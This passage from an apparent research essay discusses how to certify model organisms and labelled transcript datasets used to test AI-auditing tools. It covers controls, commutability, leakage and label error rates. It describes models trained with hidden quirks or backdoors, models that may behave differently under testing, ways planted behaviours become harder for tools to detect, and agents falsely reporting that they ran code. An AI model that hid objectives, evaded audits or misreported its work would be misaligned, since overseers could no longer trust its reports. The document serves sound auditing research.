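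An issuer can't yet use such a result to calculate the probability that a control is clean, because the researchers have not established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates. The method requires examples, so it can test only for behaviours somebody has thought of, and it doesn't reveal the trigger.

Another weakness is that the result depends on the fraction of parameters chosen. For most of the small models, the difference was greatest at 3–10% of the parameters, but for laziness it was greatest at 10–50%. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model needed 15–25% to recover its tendency to express distress, while in another 5% was enough. An issuer who tried seven fractions and reported the most convenient one could make a doubtful control appear to lack the behaviour, so issuers should fix the fractions and the passing criterion in advance.

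### Matched controls

Kane and colleagues trained each control from the same base model as its model organism, with the same adapter settings. The control's training data had the same user prompts and the same system prompts indicating that nobody would review the response, but only good answers. These matched controls help identify a tool that merely detects fine-tuning, because it should flag them about as often as model organisms. The same tool would look perfect if the controls were unmodified base models.

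The control did not exactly match the model organism that omits risks, which had 7,188 training examples to the control's 3,594. Both models went through their data five times, so the model organism had about twice as much training, and a tool that responds to the amount of training could distinguish them on that basis. Adding ordinary conversations to the control's data would even out the counts. At a minimum, the issuer should publish both counts.

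Matching may also have exaggerated the success of limited-parameter finetuning. The controls had been trained on thousands of examples of the opposite of the bad behaviour, which might make them slower to learn the bad behaviour than a model without that training. The comparisons among the model organisms and on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B don't have this problem, and they also support the method.

An issuer who trains a control knows what data went into that training. It is possible to check all of 3,594 examples for traces of the behaviour, but not every possible prompt. However, the issuer knows only the data from the last stage of the model's training. Developers of base models seldom publish all their training data, and the issuer's records would not show a behaviour inherited from the base model, such as Qwen's pretence of running code.

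### Can behavioural tests support a claim of absence?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of a model's outputs can show that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one. The argument is sound, and the rule of three doesn't overcome it. The rule assumes that testing doesn't change how the subject behaves. This holds for cotton seeds, but a model might treat test prompts differently from other prompts.

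The argument applies to fewer control labels than the paper's title suggests, because Seth and Sankarapu restrict it to properties such as hidden objectives and deception. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for bounded claims, such as a limit on bias. A label such as "Flatters users in fewer than 0.1% of responses to prompts of this kind" makes a bounded claim. But an issuer shouldn't certify that a model "has no secret loyalty", which is an unbounded claim, on the basis of prompts alone, however many it uses. Seth and Sankarapu are also writing about commercial models that outsiders have to assess, whereas the issuer of a control may have trained it and can open its training data to inspection.

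One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, including from *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read its internal activity. It cites probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. For certifying controls, this is partly circular, because measuring the 1% required responses already labelled honest. If an issuer then discards every control that a probe flags, that probe's false-alarm rate on the remaining controls will be zero by construction, so they can't be used to measure it. Screening with limited-parameter finetuning would raise the same difficulty. A certificate should therefore list the issuer's screening methods, so that people testing those methods can choose other controls.

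Seth and Sankarapu concede that internal evidence could prove as fragile as behavioural evidence, and call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would revise their position if behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release, or if internal methods proved no better. Limited-parameter finetuning is an awkward case for them because testers change the model's parameters but judge only its outputs. If the method's error rates prove low, testers may be able to find some hidden behaviours without interpreting the model's internal activity.

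### A written-out absence statement

An absence statement should combine the training history, the matching, a bounded test and a list of the other searches. The example below covers a control for the invented model organism that praises Anthropic employees' writing. The figures are also invented.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | When users say that they work at Anthropic and ask for feedback, the model praises their writing without mentioning its faults in fewer than 0.11% of responses (95% confidence). |
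| **Provenance** | The issuer trained the model from the attached base model. Two people searched all the added training data and found no example of the behaviour. The base model's training data are not public. |
| **Matched training** | Same base model, adapter settings, prompts and number of training steps as the model organism, with ordinary feedback in every answer. |
| **Bounded test** | 3,000 separately written trigger prompts, one response each. The judge flagged 84 responses. Two people read them all and found that none showed the behaviour. The bound allows for the judge's sensitivity of 0.95. |
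| **Check that the test works** | The model organism showed the behaviour in 75% of responses to the same prompts. |
| **Other searches** | Ten attached attacks, 100 responses each: no hits. Limited-parameter finetuning at 5% and 10%, fixed in advance: the control learned the behaviour no faster than the base model. |
| **Not covered** | Other kinds of flattery, other triggers, conversations of more than one turn, and hidden objectives of any kind. |
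| **Not suitable for** | Measuring the false-alarm rate of limited-parameter finetuning, because the issuer used it to screen this model. |

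## Reporting side effects and how far results carry over to other models

The kind of certificate described so far states how often the fixture misbehaves. Most testers, though, want to know whether a tool that catches the fixture would also catch a model that had learned the same behaviour by accident. An accurate trigger rate can't settle that, because training the behaviour into a model also changes other things about it, and a tool may respond to those changes. Medical laboratories have long had the same problem with manufactured reference materials.

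### When a correct value is not enough

Slides from the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, describe two methods for measuring ceruloplasmin, a protein that carries copper in the blood. Laboratories had calibrated both methods with the same certified material, a freeze-dried serum called ERM-DA470. Both methods gave the certified value of 205 mg/L for this serum but disagreed on samples from patients, so checking them only on the reference material would not have revealed the disagreement.

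The serum lacked *commutability*. A material is commutable if measuring methods respond to it as they do to real samples with the same content. Braga and Panteghini (2019), in *Commutability of reference and control materials*, trace the term to a 1973 definition that covered only enzymes. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that commutability is a property of a material with a particular pair of methods, so a material can be commutable for one pair but not for another.

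Suppose that method B reads higher than method A by an average of *D*(samples) on patients' samples and by *D*(material) on the reference material. The non-commutability bias is the difference between the two:

*d* = *D*(material) − *D*(samples)

The material is commutable for this pair if *d* lies within a limit chosen in advance. If the confidence interval for *d* crosses the limit, the result is "inconclusive". *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, a study of vitamin D measurements, reports that this happens often when the methods are imprecise and the limit is tight.

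Materials made from real samples tend to be more commutable than engineered ones. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* compared several candidate materials for checking tests of troponin, a protein doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Pooled human serum was commutable for every pair of tests. Diluted preparations of a purified standard were commutable for two of the six pairs, with biases from −65% to 124% on the others. Pig serum wasn't commutable for any pair, and one test didn't react to it at all.

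A model organism is an engineered material too. Suppose tool A questions a model, tool B reads its internal activity, and each catches half of the models that have accidentally learned to flatter. On model organisms, A still catches half but B catches 95%. The bias *d* is 45 percentage points, and a tester who compared the tools on model organisms would prefer B for an advantage it doesn't have in practice. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, a review of blood tests for tumour DNA, warns that non-commutable controls can lead to "over-optimistic performance claims" in this way.

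There is good reason to expect such a bias, because developers of model organisms usually train on a small dataset about one subject, which leaves a concentrated trace. Minder and colleagues, whose work Szablewski and colleagues build on, took the average difference in internal activity between such a model and its base model, and added it back while the model wrote. The exaggerated text was often enough to reveal the planted quirk, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. A model that learned the quirk from a few examples among millions would probably have a fainter trace, or none that this method could detect.

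### One behaviour planted in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They planted their three harmless quirks in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using three kinds of training material: example conversations; synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that mention the quirk indirectly; and pairs of answers from which the model learns to prefer the one with the quirk. Training on such pairs is called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). They used each kind of material both alone and mixed half and half with unrelated text, which makes six methods.

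For the seventh method, they repeated the preference stage of OLMo's original training, whose data are public, and added preference pairs that showed the quirk, which made up less than 2.5% of the data. This "integrated" method comes closest of the seven to how a developer might give a model a quirk by accident. Three quirks, seven methods and two base models give 42 models. Retraining some of them with the data in a different order, or with data from another source, brought the total to 61.

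Most versions of a quirk had trigger rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's, so differences in how easily a tool found the quirk would not simply reflect how often the model showed it. The researchers then tried four tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.
- *Steering* is Minder and colleagues' technique of adding the difference in activity back into the model. A second language model then guesses the quirk from the resulting text.
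- The *logit lens* converts internal activity directly into the words that it favours.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same with a correction that makes the model's earlier layers easier to read.

The table gives the logit-lens results for five OLMo models that mention submarines in military contexts. Each reading is the average probability assigned to words related to the quirk, so a higher reading means the quirk is easier to see. The researchers left out the two versions trained on documents because ordinary questioning already revealed their quirk.

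| Training method | Trigger rate | Logit-lens reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrated DPO** | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| **DPO, mixed with unrelated data** | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| **DPO alone** | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| **Conversations, mixed with unrelated data** | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| **Conversations alone** | 75.2% | 0.687 |

All five models would have nearly the same certified value, but their readings differ by a factor of 20, and the lowest reading comes from the model that shows the quirk most often. A developer who tested the logit lens only on the last model would think the method was excellent.

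The ranking of the methods also varied by quirk, by tool and sometimes by base model. The integrated models were usually among the hardest to read. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 10.8% of the time on these models, against an average of 41.1% for all the trained ones. Mixing in unrelated data, which is often recommended to make the test more realistic, had inconsistent effects. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find twice, easier twice and changed little in the other four. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the gaps between methods. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which the tools seldom found anyway.

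They also trained 96 "student" models on answers written by other models with the quirk, always using a different base model for the student. Activation oracles found the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on the students of trained models, and in only 5.6% when the teacher had been trained with DPO, so training students is an easy way to make difficult fixtures. One possible reason for the low rates is that students are trained on the teacher's ordinary prose, not on the rather artificial text used to train the teacher.

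The results don't show which of these models, if any, resembles a natural case, but they make it very unlikely that all of them do, unless natural cases vary just as widely. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on many kinds of model organism and not treating any single model's result as meaningful. This is a reason for issuers to certify fixtures in sets, with one behaviour planted in several ways at matched trigger rates. The study's models had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model that deceives its users.

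Most of the strongest results also depended on comparing the model organism with its base model. An auditor of a commercial model may not have an earlier version to compare it with. The certificate should therefore state whether testers receive the base model, and anyone who reports a tool's score should state whether the tool used it.

### Measuring the damage

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for the trigger rate. Wang and colleagues argue that a model organism should meet two further criteria as well. It should keep the general capabilities of its base model, and its outputs and internal activity should look natural. They measure four things and convert each to a score on which 1 means "no different from the base model":

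knowledge = min(*K*/*K*₀, 1)

chat quality = min(*Q*/*Q*₀, 1)

naturalness of reasoning = min(2(1 − *d*), 1)

naturalness of activity = 1 − *a*

*K* is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and *Q* is its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions that a language model marks out of 10. *K*₀ and *Q*₀ are the base model's results. For *d*, both models solve the same mathematics problems, and a judge that has seen a few examples tries to tell which model produced which reasoning. A judge that can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. For *a*, the researchers translate the average difference in internal activity into words and calculate the share of those words that relate to the planted behaviour.

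They applied these measures to 80 models from Pando, a public suite by Zhong and colleagues. Each Pando model answers yes or no to whether somebody should buy a car, following a hidden rule about features such as price and brand. The released models kept 85.7% of the base model's chat quality but only 46.7% of the naturalness of its reasoning, which means the judge could identify their reasoning about 77% of the time. One of the models, trained to answer with a single word, gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who relies on asking for explanations would do badly on that model even if the method works on normal models.

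The damage was largely avoidable. When Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models by DPO to follow the same rules equally well, the two scores rose to about 94% and 88%. Some other Pando models, which had unrelated web text or instructions mixed into their training, were worse than the originals, and the judge recognised their reasoning at least 96% of the time. The researchers saw a milder form of this in their own medical models, where mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, apparently because the models picked up features of the added text's style, such as bullet points. An issuer who mixes in data to hide traces in a model's internal activity may therefore create new traces in its written reasoning.

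Another remedy is to shrink the planted change. If *W*₀ is a matrix of the base model and *W* the same matrix after training, the issuer can release

(1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*

with *q* between 0 and 1. For an adapter, this only means multiplying its contribution by *q*. In one of the age-biased medical models, reducing *q* to 0.8 left the trigger rate essentially unchanged, while the medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the base model's. At 0.6 and below, the trigger rate was too low. The issuer would have to choose *q* before measuring anything for the certificate, because each value gives a different fixture.

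Side effects don't distort every tool's score in the same direction. Wang and colleagues re-ran two of the tools on 19 of the OLMo models. The quirk was easier to read with the logit lens, used without the base model, in models that had kept more of their knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). So a damaged model could make this tool look worse than it is. Most of this pattern comes from the difference between DPO and other training. Scores for activation oracles did not correlate significantly with any of the measures. In the medical models, the direction depended on the bias. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more medical accuracy, while those with a gender bias revealed less of it when they had kept more chat quality.

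In the Pando models, simple rules were both easier to guess and less damaging to plant, so better chat quality and knowledge at first seemed to go with better results for nearly every tool. The same correlation appeared for a method that saw only ten of the model's yes-or-no answers and could not have benefited from its chat skills. Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids this problem, and it left a robust link for only one of the nine methods, the logit lens. Because all this evidence is correlational, a tester can use side-effect scores as a warning about a fixture but not to correct a tool's result.

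### "Fried" models and leaked documents

The Arcadia Alignment team that found the faulty thinking blocks in AuditBench's Qwen models in June 2026 also tested models trained to play characters and models with emergent misalignment. The team's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* is an informal note on two or three weeks of work. Most of the models did well on MMLU, but none stayed close to its own base model on all the tests. The models followed instructions considerably less well than their base models. Almost all of them also lost a good deal of *preference coherence*, a score from 0 to 1 for how consistent a model's preferences are, and the drop appeared at every model size the team tried.

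A commenter replied that only the result on preference coherence might point to something real. The commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or to flatter can hardly be expected to follow precise instructions or do well in exams, and that the drops on MMLU were small. The commenter considered the models' conspicuous quirks a problem for stress tests of auditing tools but not for the other studies that use such models. The reply is persuasive about what counts as a defect, but issuers should still report the numbers, because a drop that is harmless in one study may spoil another, and only the user knows how the model will be used.

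Some of AuditBench's Qwen models learned their behaviour from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. In the most serious finding for auditing, Arcadia Alignment ran these models without the system prompt that assigns them the role of PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 completions still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, Nexus. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, the flattering model brought up PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

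The team examined 300 of these completions more closely. In 41% of them, the prompt was unrelated to AI or the model's identity, and about half of that group also described the planted behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Multiplying the shares gives about 3% of all completions, so an auditor who collected a hundred answers to unrelated prompts could expect about three to reveal the planted behaviour. The team didn't use the intended system prompt for this count, and the rate might be different with it. But auditors often test a model without its system prompt, so the certificate should cover that case.

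In a comment on the same note, a small group of independent researchers reported finding leakage in many public model organisms outside AuditBench, including some with backdoors. They have the model organism continue a large number of opening phrases, then rank the texts by how much more probable each continuation is under the model organism than under a trusted reference model. The top 10 or 100 texts very often reveal the planted behaviour, sometimes by repeating training examples word for word.

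The same researchers report that an auditor using this method detected the behaviour in AuditBench's models at an average rate of 0.73, though they were still finalising that result. They say the method beat every other tool tested on the suite and nearly solved it for the models trained on documents. They also conclude that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, so the score may be a poor measure of the method's value against one. If the concern is instead a backdoor deliberately planted by fine-tuning, the real model may well leak too, and the suite could be a fair test.

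### The missing natural cases

Testing a fixture's commutability would require a set of models that had acquired the behaviour without anyone planting it. The tester would run two tools on these models and on the fixture, then calculate *d*. Too few such models exist at present. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes produces false reports of having run code, is a candidate for one behaviour, and its parameters are public. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o would have been another candidate, but outsiders never had its parameters. Models with emergent misalignment are an intermediate case, because someone chooses the narrow training that causes the broad misbehaviour without planting that misbehaviour directly.

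For behaviours such as scheming, there may be no confirmed natural cases. Virologists have a milder version of this difficulty, because they have some patients' samples to check a standard against. The World Health Organization's standard for cytomegalovirus is made of virus grown in tissue culture, since it is hard to get enough suitable material from patients. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that the standard behaves differently in whole blood, and that laboratories don't routinely assess commutability even though international guidance requires it.

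A collection of natural cases would have its own bias. Somebody has to discover a behaviour before anyone can label the model, so the collection would contain only failures that existing methods can find. If people found most of the cases by questioning the models, tools that use questioning would have an unfair advantage. It would help to record how each case was found.

Once a few tools have been through such a study, new ones would not need to repeat all of it. *Demonstrating commutability of an existing certified reference material* (Miller, Deprez and colleagues, 2026) describes how a laboratory can add a measuring method that was not in the original assessment. The laboratory compares the new method with an established one that measures the same thing equally selectively and for which the material has already been shown to be commutable. Auditing tools change quickly, so a similar shortcut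 would be valuable, but a first study would have to be done before anyone could use it.

### A side-effect panel for the certificate

Until then, an issuer can report the side effects and leave users to judge. The panel below gives invented figures for the invented model organism that praises Anthropic employees' writing. The issuer measures everything under the certified serving setup except where noted.

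| Measure | Base model | Fixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge:** accuracy on MMLU | 82% | 81% |
| **Chat quality:** MT-Bench score out of 10 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| **Instruction following:** share of precise instructions obeyed | 88% | 79% |
| **Naturalness of reasoning:** how often a judge can tell the fixture's mathematics solutions from the base model's | 50% (guessing) | 58% |
| **Traces in internal activity:** share of decoded words that relate to praise or Anthropic | 0% (by definition) | 4% |
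| **Leakage:** share of 5,000 completions, without the system prompt, that repeat names or passages from the training data | 0% | 2% |

The issuer should publish the raw results, because Wang and colleagues' scores are capped at 1 and so don't show any improvement over the base model. For example, one of the submarine models scored 42.8% on MMLU, against 38.6% for its base model, and users may want to know about this departure too. The issuer should also give an uncertainty for each figure. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the OLMo models' scores had margins of about half a point, or 10% of the base model's score, and the small drop in chat quality in the example could easily be noise. The panel should include preference coherence if the fixture is supposed to pursue a goal, but it is optional for one meant to flatter.

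None of these measures should become a target. Both research teams warn that developers could train models to score well on such tests without making them any more realistic. For that reason, the panel has no pass mark, and the issuer follows it with a statement of limits:

"Commutability has not been established for any pair of tools, because no naturally occurring models with this behaviour were available for comparison. This fixture is suitable for checking whether a tool that questions models can detect the certified behaviour. It is not suitable for ranking such tools against tools that read internal activity, testing methods that search for memorised training text, studies that depend on precise instruction following, or estimating how often any tool would detect flattery that arose by accident."

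## Certifying labelled datasets and transcripts

Some auditing tools read transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and flag the ones in which it misbehaved, without questioning the model. To test such a tool, researchers need transcripts that are already labelled.

A model organism has one label, which the issuer can support with thousands of responses, but a dataset of 2,000 transcripts has 2,000 labels, and few issuers have the resources to verify them all. They can instead certify the *label error rate*, the share of labels that are wrong. Datasets are also easier to cheat on, even by accident. If a tool uses a language model trained on the transcripts and their labels, it may simply reproduce the labels.

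### Precedents in statistics and genetics

Statistical software can get simple calculations wrong because computers round numbers at every step. Since 1997, developers have been able to test their programs on NIST's *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)*, an online collection of 58 datasets with certified results for averages, analysis of variance and regression. Some of the data come from real experiments, and some are artificial and designed to make a particular calculation difficult. For the linear problems, NIST carried 500 digits through every step so that rounding could not affect the answer. For nonlinear regression, which was harder, NIST offers only "best-available" solutions, each confirmed with at least two algorithms and software packages. In 2003 it added six datasets for a Bayesian method, using models whose answers can be calculated from a formula. Stata's developers publish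 their program's results on the collection.

These labels have practically no errors because they follow from mathematics. Labels on transcripts are more like those of Genome in a Bottle, a consortium hosted by NIST. Laboratories use software to find a person's *variants*, the differences between their DNA and a reference genome. They can test the software on data from one of seven people whose variants the consortium has listed.

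Nobody can calculate the correct list, so the consortium combined several sequencing technologies, using expert rules about where to trust each one (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*). It left out regions where all the technologies might be wrong, or where they disagreed and nobody could tell why. For the best-studied genome, version 4.2.1 of the list covers 92% of the reference, not counting the sex chromosomes.

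The issuer of a transcript dataset can also leave out items with no clear answer, but this makes the test easier. Version 3.3.2 of the genome list excluded most of the long duplicated stretches, which are hard to read. One standard set of results seemed to have missed 1,960 single-letter variants when measured against that version, but had missed 16,615 when measured against version 4.2.1. The certificate should therefore state how many items the issuer dropped and why.

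The consortium also looked for contradictions. Two of its sets each contain the genomes of a mother, father and son, and the son's variants should come from his parents. In one family, about 0.05% of variants broke the rules of inheritance, and the consortium excluded those that could not be new mutations. An issuer of transcripts can run a similar check by searching for near-identical items with opposite labels.

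Before the release, outside experts compared their own results with a draft of the benchmark and examined a random selection of the disagreements. The consortium requires at least half of such disagreements to be errors in the experts' results rather than in the benchmark. The draft met this requirement. It was right in 433 of 452 cases in regions that the old version had covered, and in 422 of 463 elsewhere.

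This rule has an interesting consequence for datasets with yes-or-no labels. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, that a tool is wrong on a share *t* of the items, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The tool and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreements due to the tool = *t*(1 − *e*)

disagreements due to the labels = *e*(1 − *t*)

The two are equal when *t* = *e*, so a dataset meets the rule only for tools that make at least as many mistakes as its labels contain. As tools improve, a dataset can become unfit for use even if its labels stay the same.

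Version 4.2.1 may be reaching that point. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) report in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* that the best software now scores close to 0.999 out of 1 on the latest benchmarks of this kind. They assembled almost the entire genome of one of the seven people and compared it with the variant list. Outside the long duplicated stretches, 219 discrepancies remained in the regions that both cover reliably, and nearly all were errors in version 4.2.1.

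### Where the labels come from

The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates the rest of the procedure. An issuer has 2,000 transcripts of AI agents doing programming tasks. Each is labelled "false report" if the agent claimed to have done something it had not, and "accurate report" otherwise.

For each transcript, the issuer should record the model that produced it, the task, the date, any later editing and the people who labelled it. Users can check this record for shortcuts in the dataset. For example, if every false report came from one model and every accurate report from another, a tool could get a perfect score by recognising the first model's style.

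People have to be able to determine the label from the evidence. "The agent lied" depends on what the agent had reason to believe. "The agent said that it ran the tests, and the log shows no test run" requires only the log, which the issuer should store with the transcript.

As with the responses used to check a judge, each transcript needs at least two independent annotators. Their raw agreement can look better than it is when one label is rare. Suppose that each of two annotators marks 5% of the transcripts as false reports and that they agree on 96% of all transcripts. They would have agreed on 90.5% by chance (0.05² + 0.95²). *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

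*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.96 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the transcripts that one annotator marked as false reports, the other marked only 60%. The labelling instructions probably need work before anyone labels the remaining items.

High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators who follow the same faulty instructions will make the same mistakes. The issuer therefore needs an audit by different people.

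### The audited sample

Once the labels are final, the issuer draws 300 of the 2,000 transcripts at random. Auditors, who don't know the existing labels, examine each one more thoroughly than the annotators did, with the full logs and as much time as they need. They find 12 wrong labels, an error rate of 4%.

The *Wilson interval* is a good choice for a small percentage like this. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

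[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)]/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 errors in 300, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. The whole dataset therefore contains about 80 wrong labels, and plausibly anywhere from 46 to 137. (The interval is slightly too wide, because it ignores that the auditors have already seen 15% of the dataset.)

After the issuer corrects the 12 errors, about 68 should remain among the 1,700 unaudited transcripts, so the overall error rate falls only from 4% to 3.4%.

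Before those corrections, a perfect tool would agree with about 96% of the labels, and that is the highest score it could honestly get. The limit could be as low as 93.1% or as high as 97.7%, given the interval. For a tool with true accuracy *a*, the expected score is

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The second term accounts for mislabelled items that the tool gets wrong, which count as correct. A tool that is right 98% of the time would score about 94.2%.

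A score above the limit should make the tester suspicious. If 4% of the labels are wrong and a tool scores 99%, it must have matched at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The tool may make the same mistakes as the annotators, or the labels may have been in its training data.

The error rate for the rarer label can also be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 transcripts are labelled "false report". A random sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, and if three of the 12 errors are among those 15, a perfect tool's measured hit rate will be about 80%. That figure is very uncertain, because three errors in 15 give an interval of 7% to 45% for the label's error rate. It would be better to audit all 100 transcripts with that label and a random sample of the others, and to certify an error rate for each label.

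### Wrong answers in two well-known benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for some time a standard measure of how well AI models write code. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it, so the tests act as the label. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

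In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults remained. The company had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail of the solution that the model could not have known, such as the name of a function that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

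The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 audited problems, which the auditors chose because errors were most likely there. The selection favours problems whose tests reject correct solutions, because these look too hard for the model. It would include few problems whose tests accept bad solutions, since these look solved. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. To estimate a rate for the whole set, OpenAI would need to audit a random sample of those 362 as well.

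The figure is more useful for judging whether the benchmark can still identify a strong model's mistakes. Under Genome in a Bottle's rule, errors in the benchmark should account for no more than half of the apparent mistakes. Here they accounted for nearly 60%, though the comparison is rough because o3 sometimes solved the faulty problems. If all 82 faulty problems were truly impossible, the highest score possible without cheating would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

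OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains the set, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked them, and Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. The change log lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

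Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, the 42% applies to the whole set. It may overstate the label error rate, because a problem can contain an error and still have the right recorded answer. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Some of any such increase may come from better answer keys rather than better models. Epoch AI kept the old version available, so running the same model on both versions would separate the two effects.

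### Keeping the labels out of training data

OpenAI also found that models had seen parts of SWE-bench Verified during training. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for at least one of them, it mentioned an unstated requirement that it could have known from the software's release notes.

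An issuer could use similar questioning to check whether a particular model was trained on the dataset. A positive result is convincing evidence that it was, but a negative result doesn't rule it out, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it. To keep public datasets out of training data, OpenAI suggests putting them behind passwords and adding *canary strings*, unusual sequences of characters that developers can search for and filter out. The strings work only if developers do this filtering.

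Training on a benchmark can be deliberate. Sentieon's *2026Q2 Update Datasheet* (2026) states that the company, which sells genome analysis software, trained its new model on versions 4.2.1 and 5.0 of the Genome in a Bottle benchmark. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but testing the model on the same data would be of little use unless the company had held some of it back from training.

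A stricter solution is to keep the data secret and bring the tools to it. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme that does this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models for NIST to test on it. All results come from the same data and scoring rules. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, not studying misbehaving models, but the arrangement would suit transcripts too. However, if a tool sends transcripts to another company's model, every test would reveal the items to that company.

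Secrecy also makes wrong labels harder to find. Anyone can inspect SWE-bench Verified and report a faulty test, but the public can see only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. The issuer of a secret dataset should therefore have outsiders do the audit under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the error rate with a few sample items. The certificate should also list everyone with access to the dataset. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

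### Pairs that differ in one fact

Another way to get reliable labels is to build the error into the item. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes copying a case that an expert has verified and changing exactly one fact in the copy. A good tool should flag the copy and accept the original. Because everything else is the same, the tool can't succeed by reacting to length, style or subject.

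Lavinda, who teaches chemistry, tried this with a laboratory report she had written about an undergraduate experiment to make adipic acid. She made five faulty versions, each with one result or quantity changed, and asked the free version of ChatGPT to evaluate each report. It found three of the five errors at first. When she added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, it found the other two, but it also raised speculative doubts about the correct report, which a test with only faulty reports would not have revealed.

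One of the errors gave the starting material as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT accepted the figure, rearranged the calculation to fit it, reported a yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. It still gave 51.2% after recognising that the unit was wrong, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. Lavinda therefore recommends scoring detection and correction separately.

The pilot, with one run per version, is far too small to measure how good ChatGPT is. Lavinda also judged the answers herself, knowing which version each belonged to. Three of the five faulty versions changed more than the intended fact. In one, the new volume of hydrogen peroxide did not match the amount stated beside it, so the report contained a second, accidental error. She recommends that future tests record a machine-readable list of the differences between the two texts, which would have revealed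 this.

For the agent transcripts, an issuer could start with one in which the agent accurately reports running the tests, then delete the test run from the log so that the claim becomes false. The tool gets a point for each pair only if it flags the altered transcript and not the original. A tool that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all transcripts at random scores about 25%. The two transcripts in a pair aren't independent, so the issuer should count pairs rather than transcripts when calculating an interval.

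Someone still has to verify the original transcript, because an unnoticed error there invalidates both transcripts in the pair. Editing can also leave traces that no real false report would have, such as a gap in the log's numbering. A tool might detect those traces instead of the false report, so a good score on pairs may not carry over to natural cases.

### Versions and change logs

Wrong labels will probably turn up after release, so the issuer needs a way to correct them without confusing users. Any change to an item or a label should produce a new version with its own number and file hashes. A score is meaningful only together with the version it came from. The issuer should keep old versions available so that people can reproduce earlier results. NIST, for example, still lists the older Genome in a Bottle benchmarks on its website but marks them "Deprecated".

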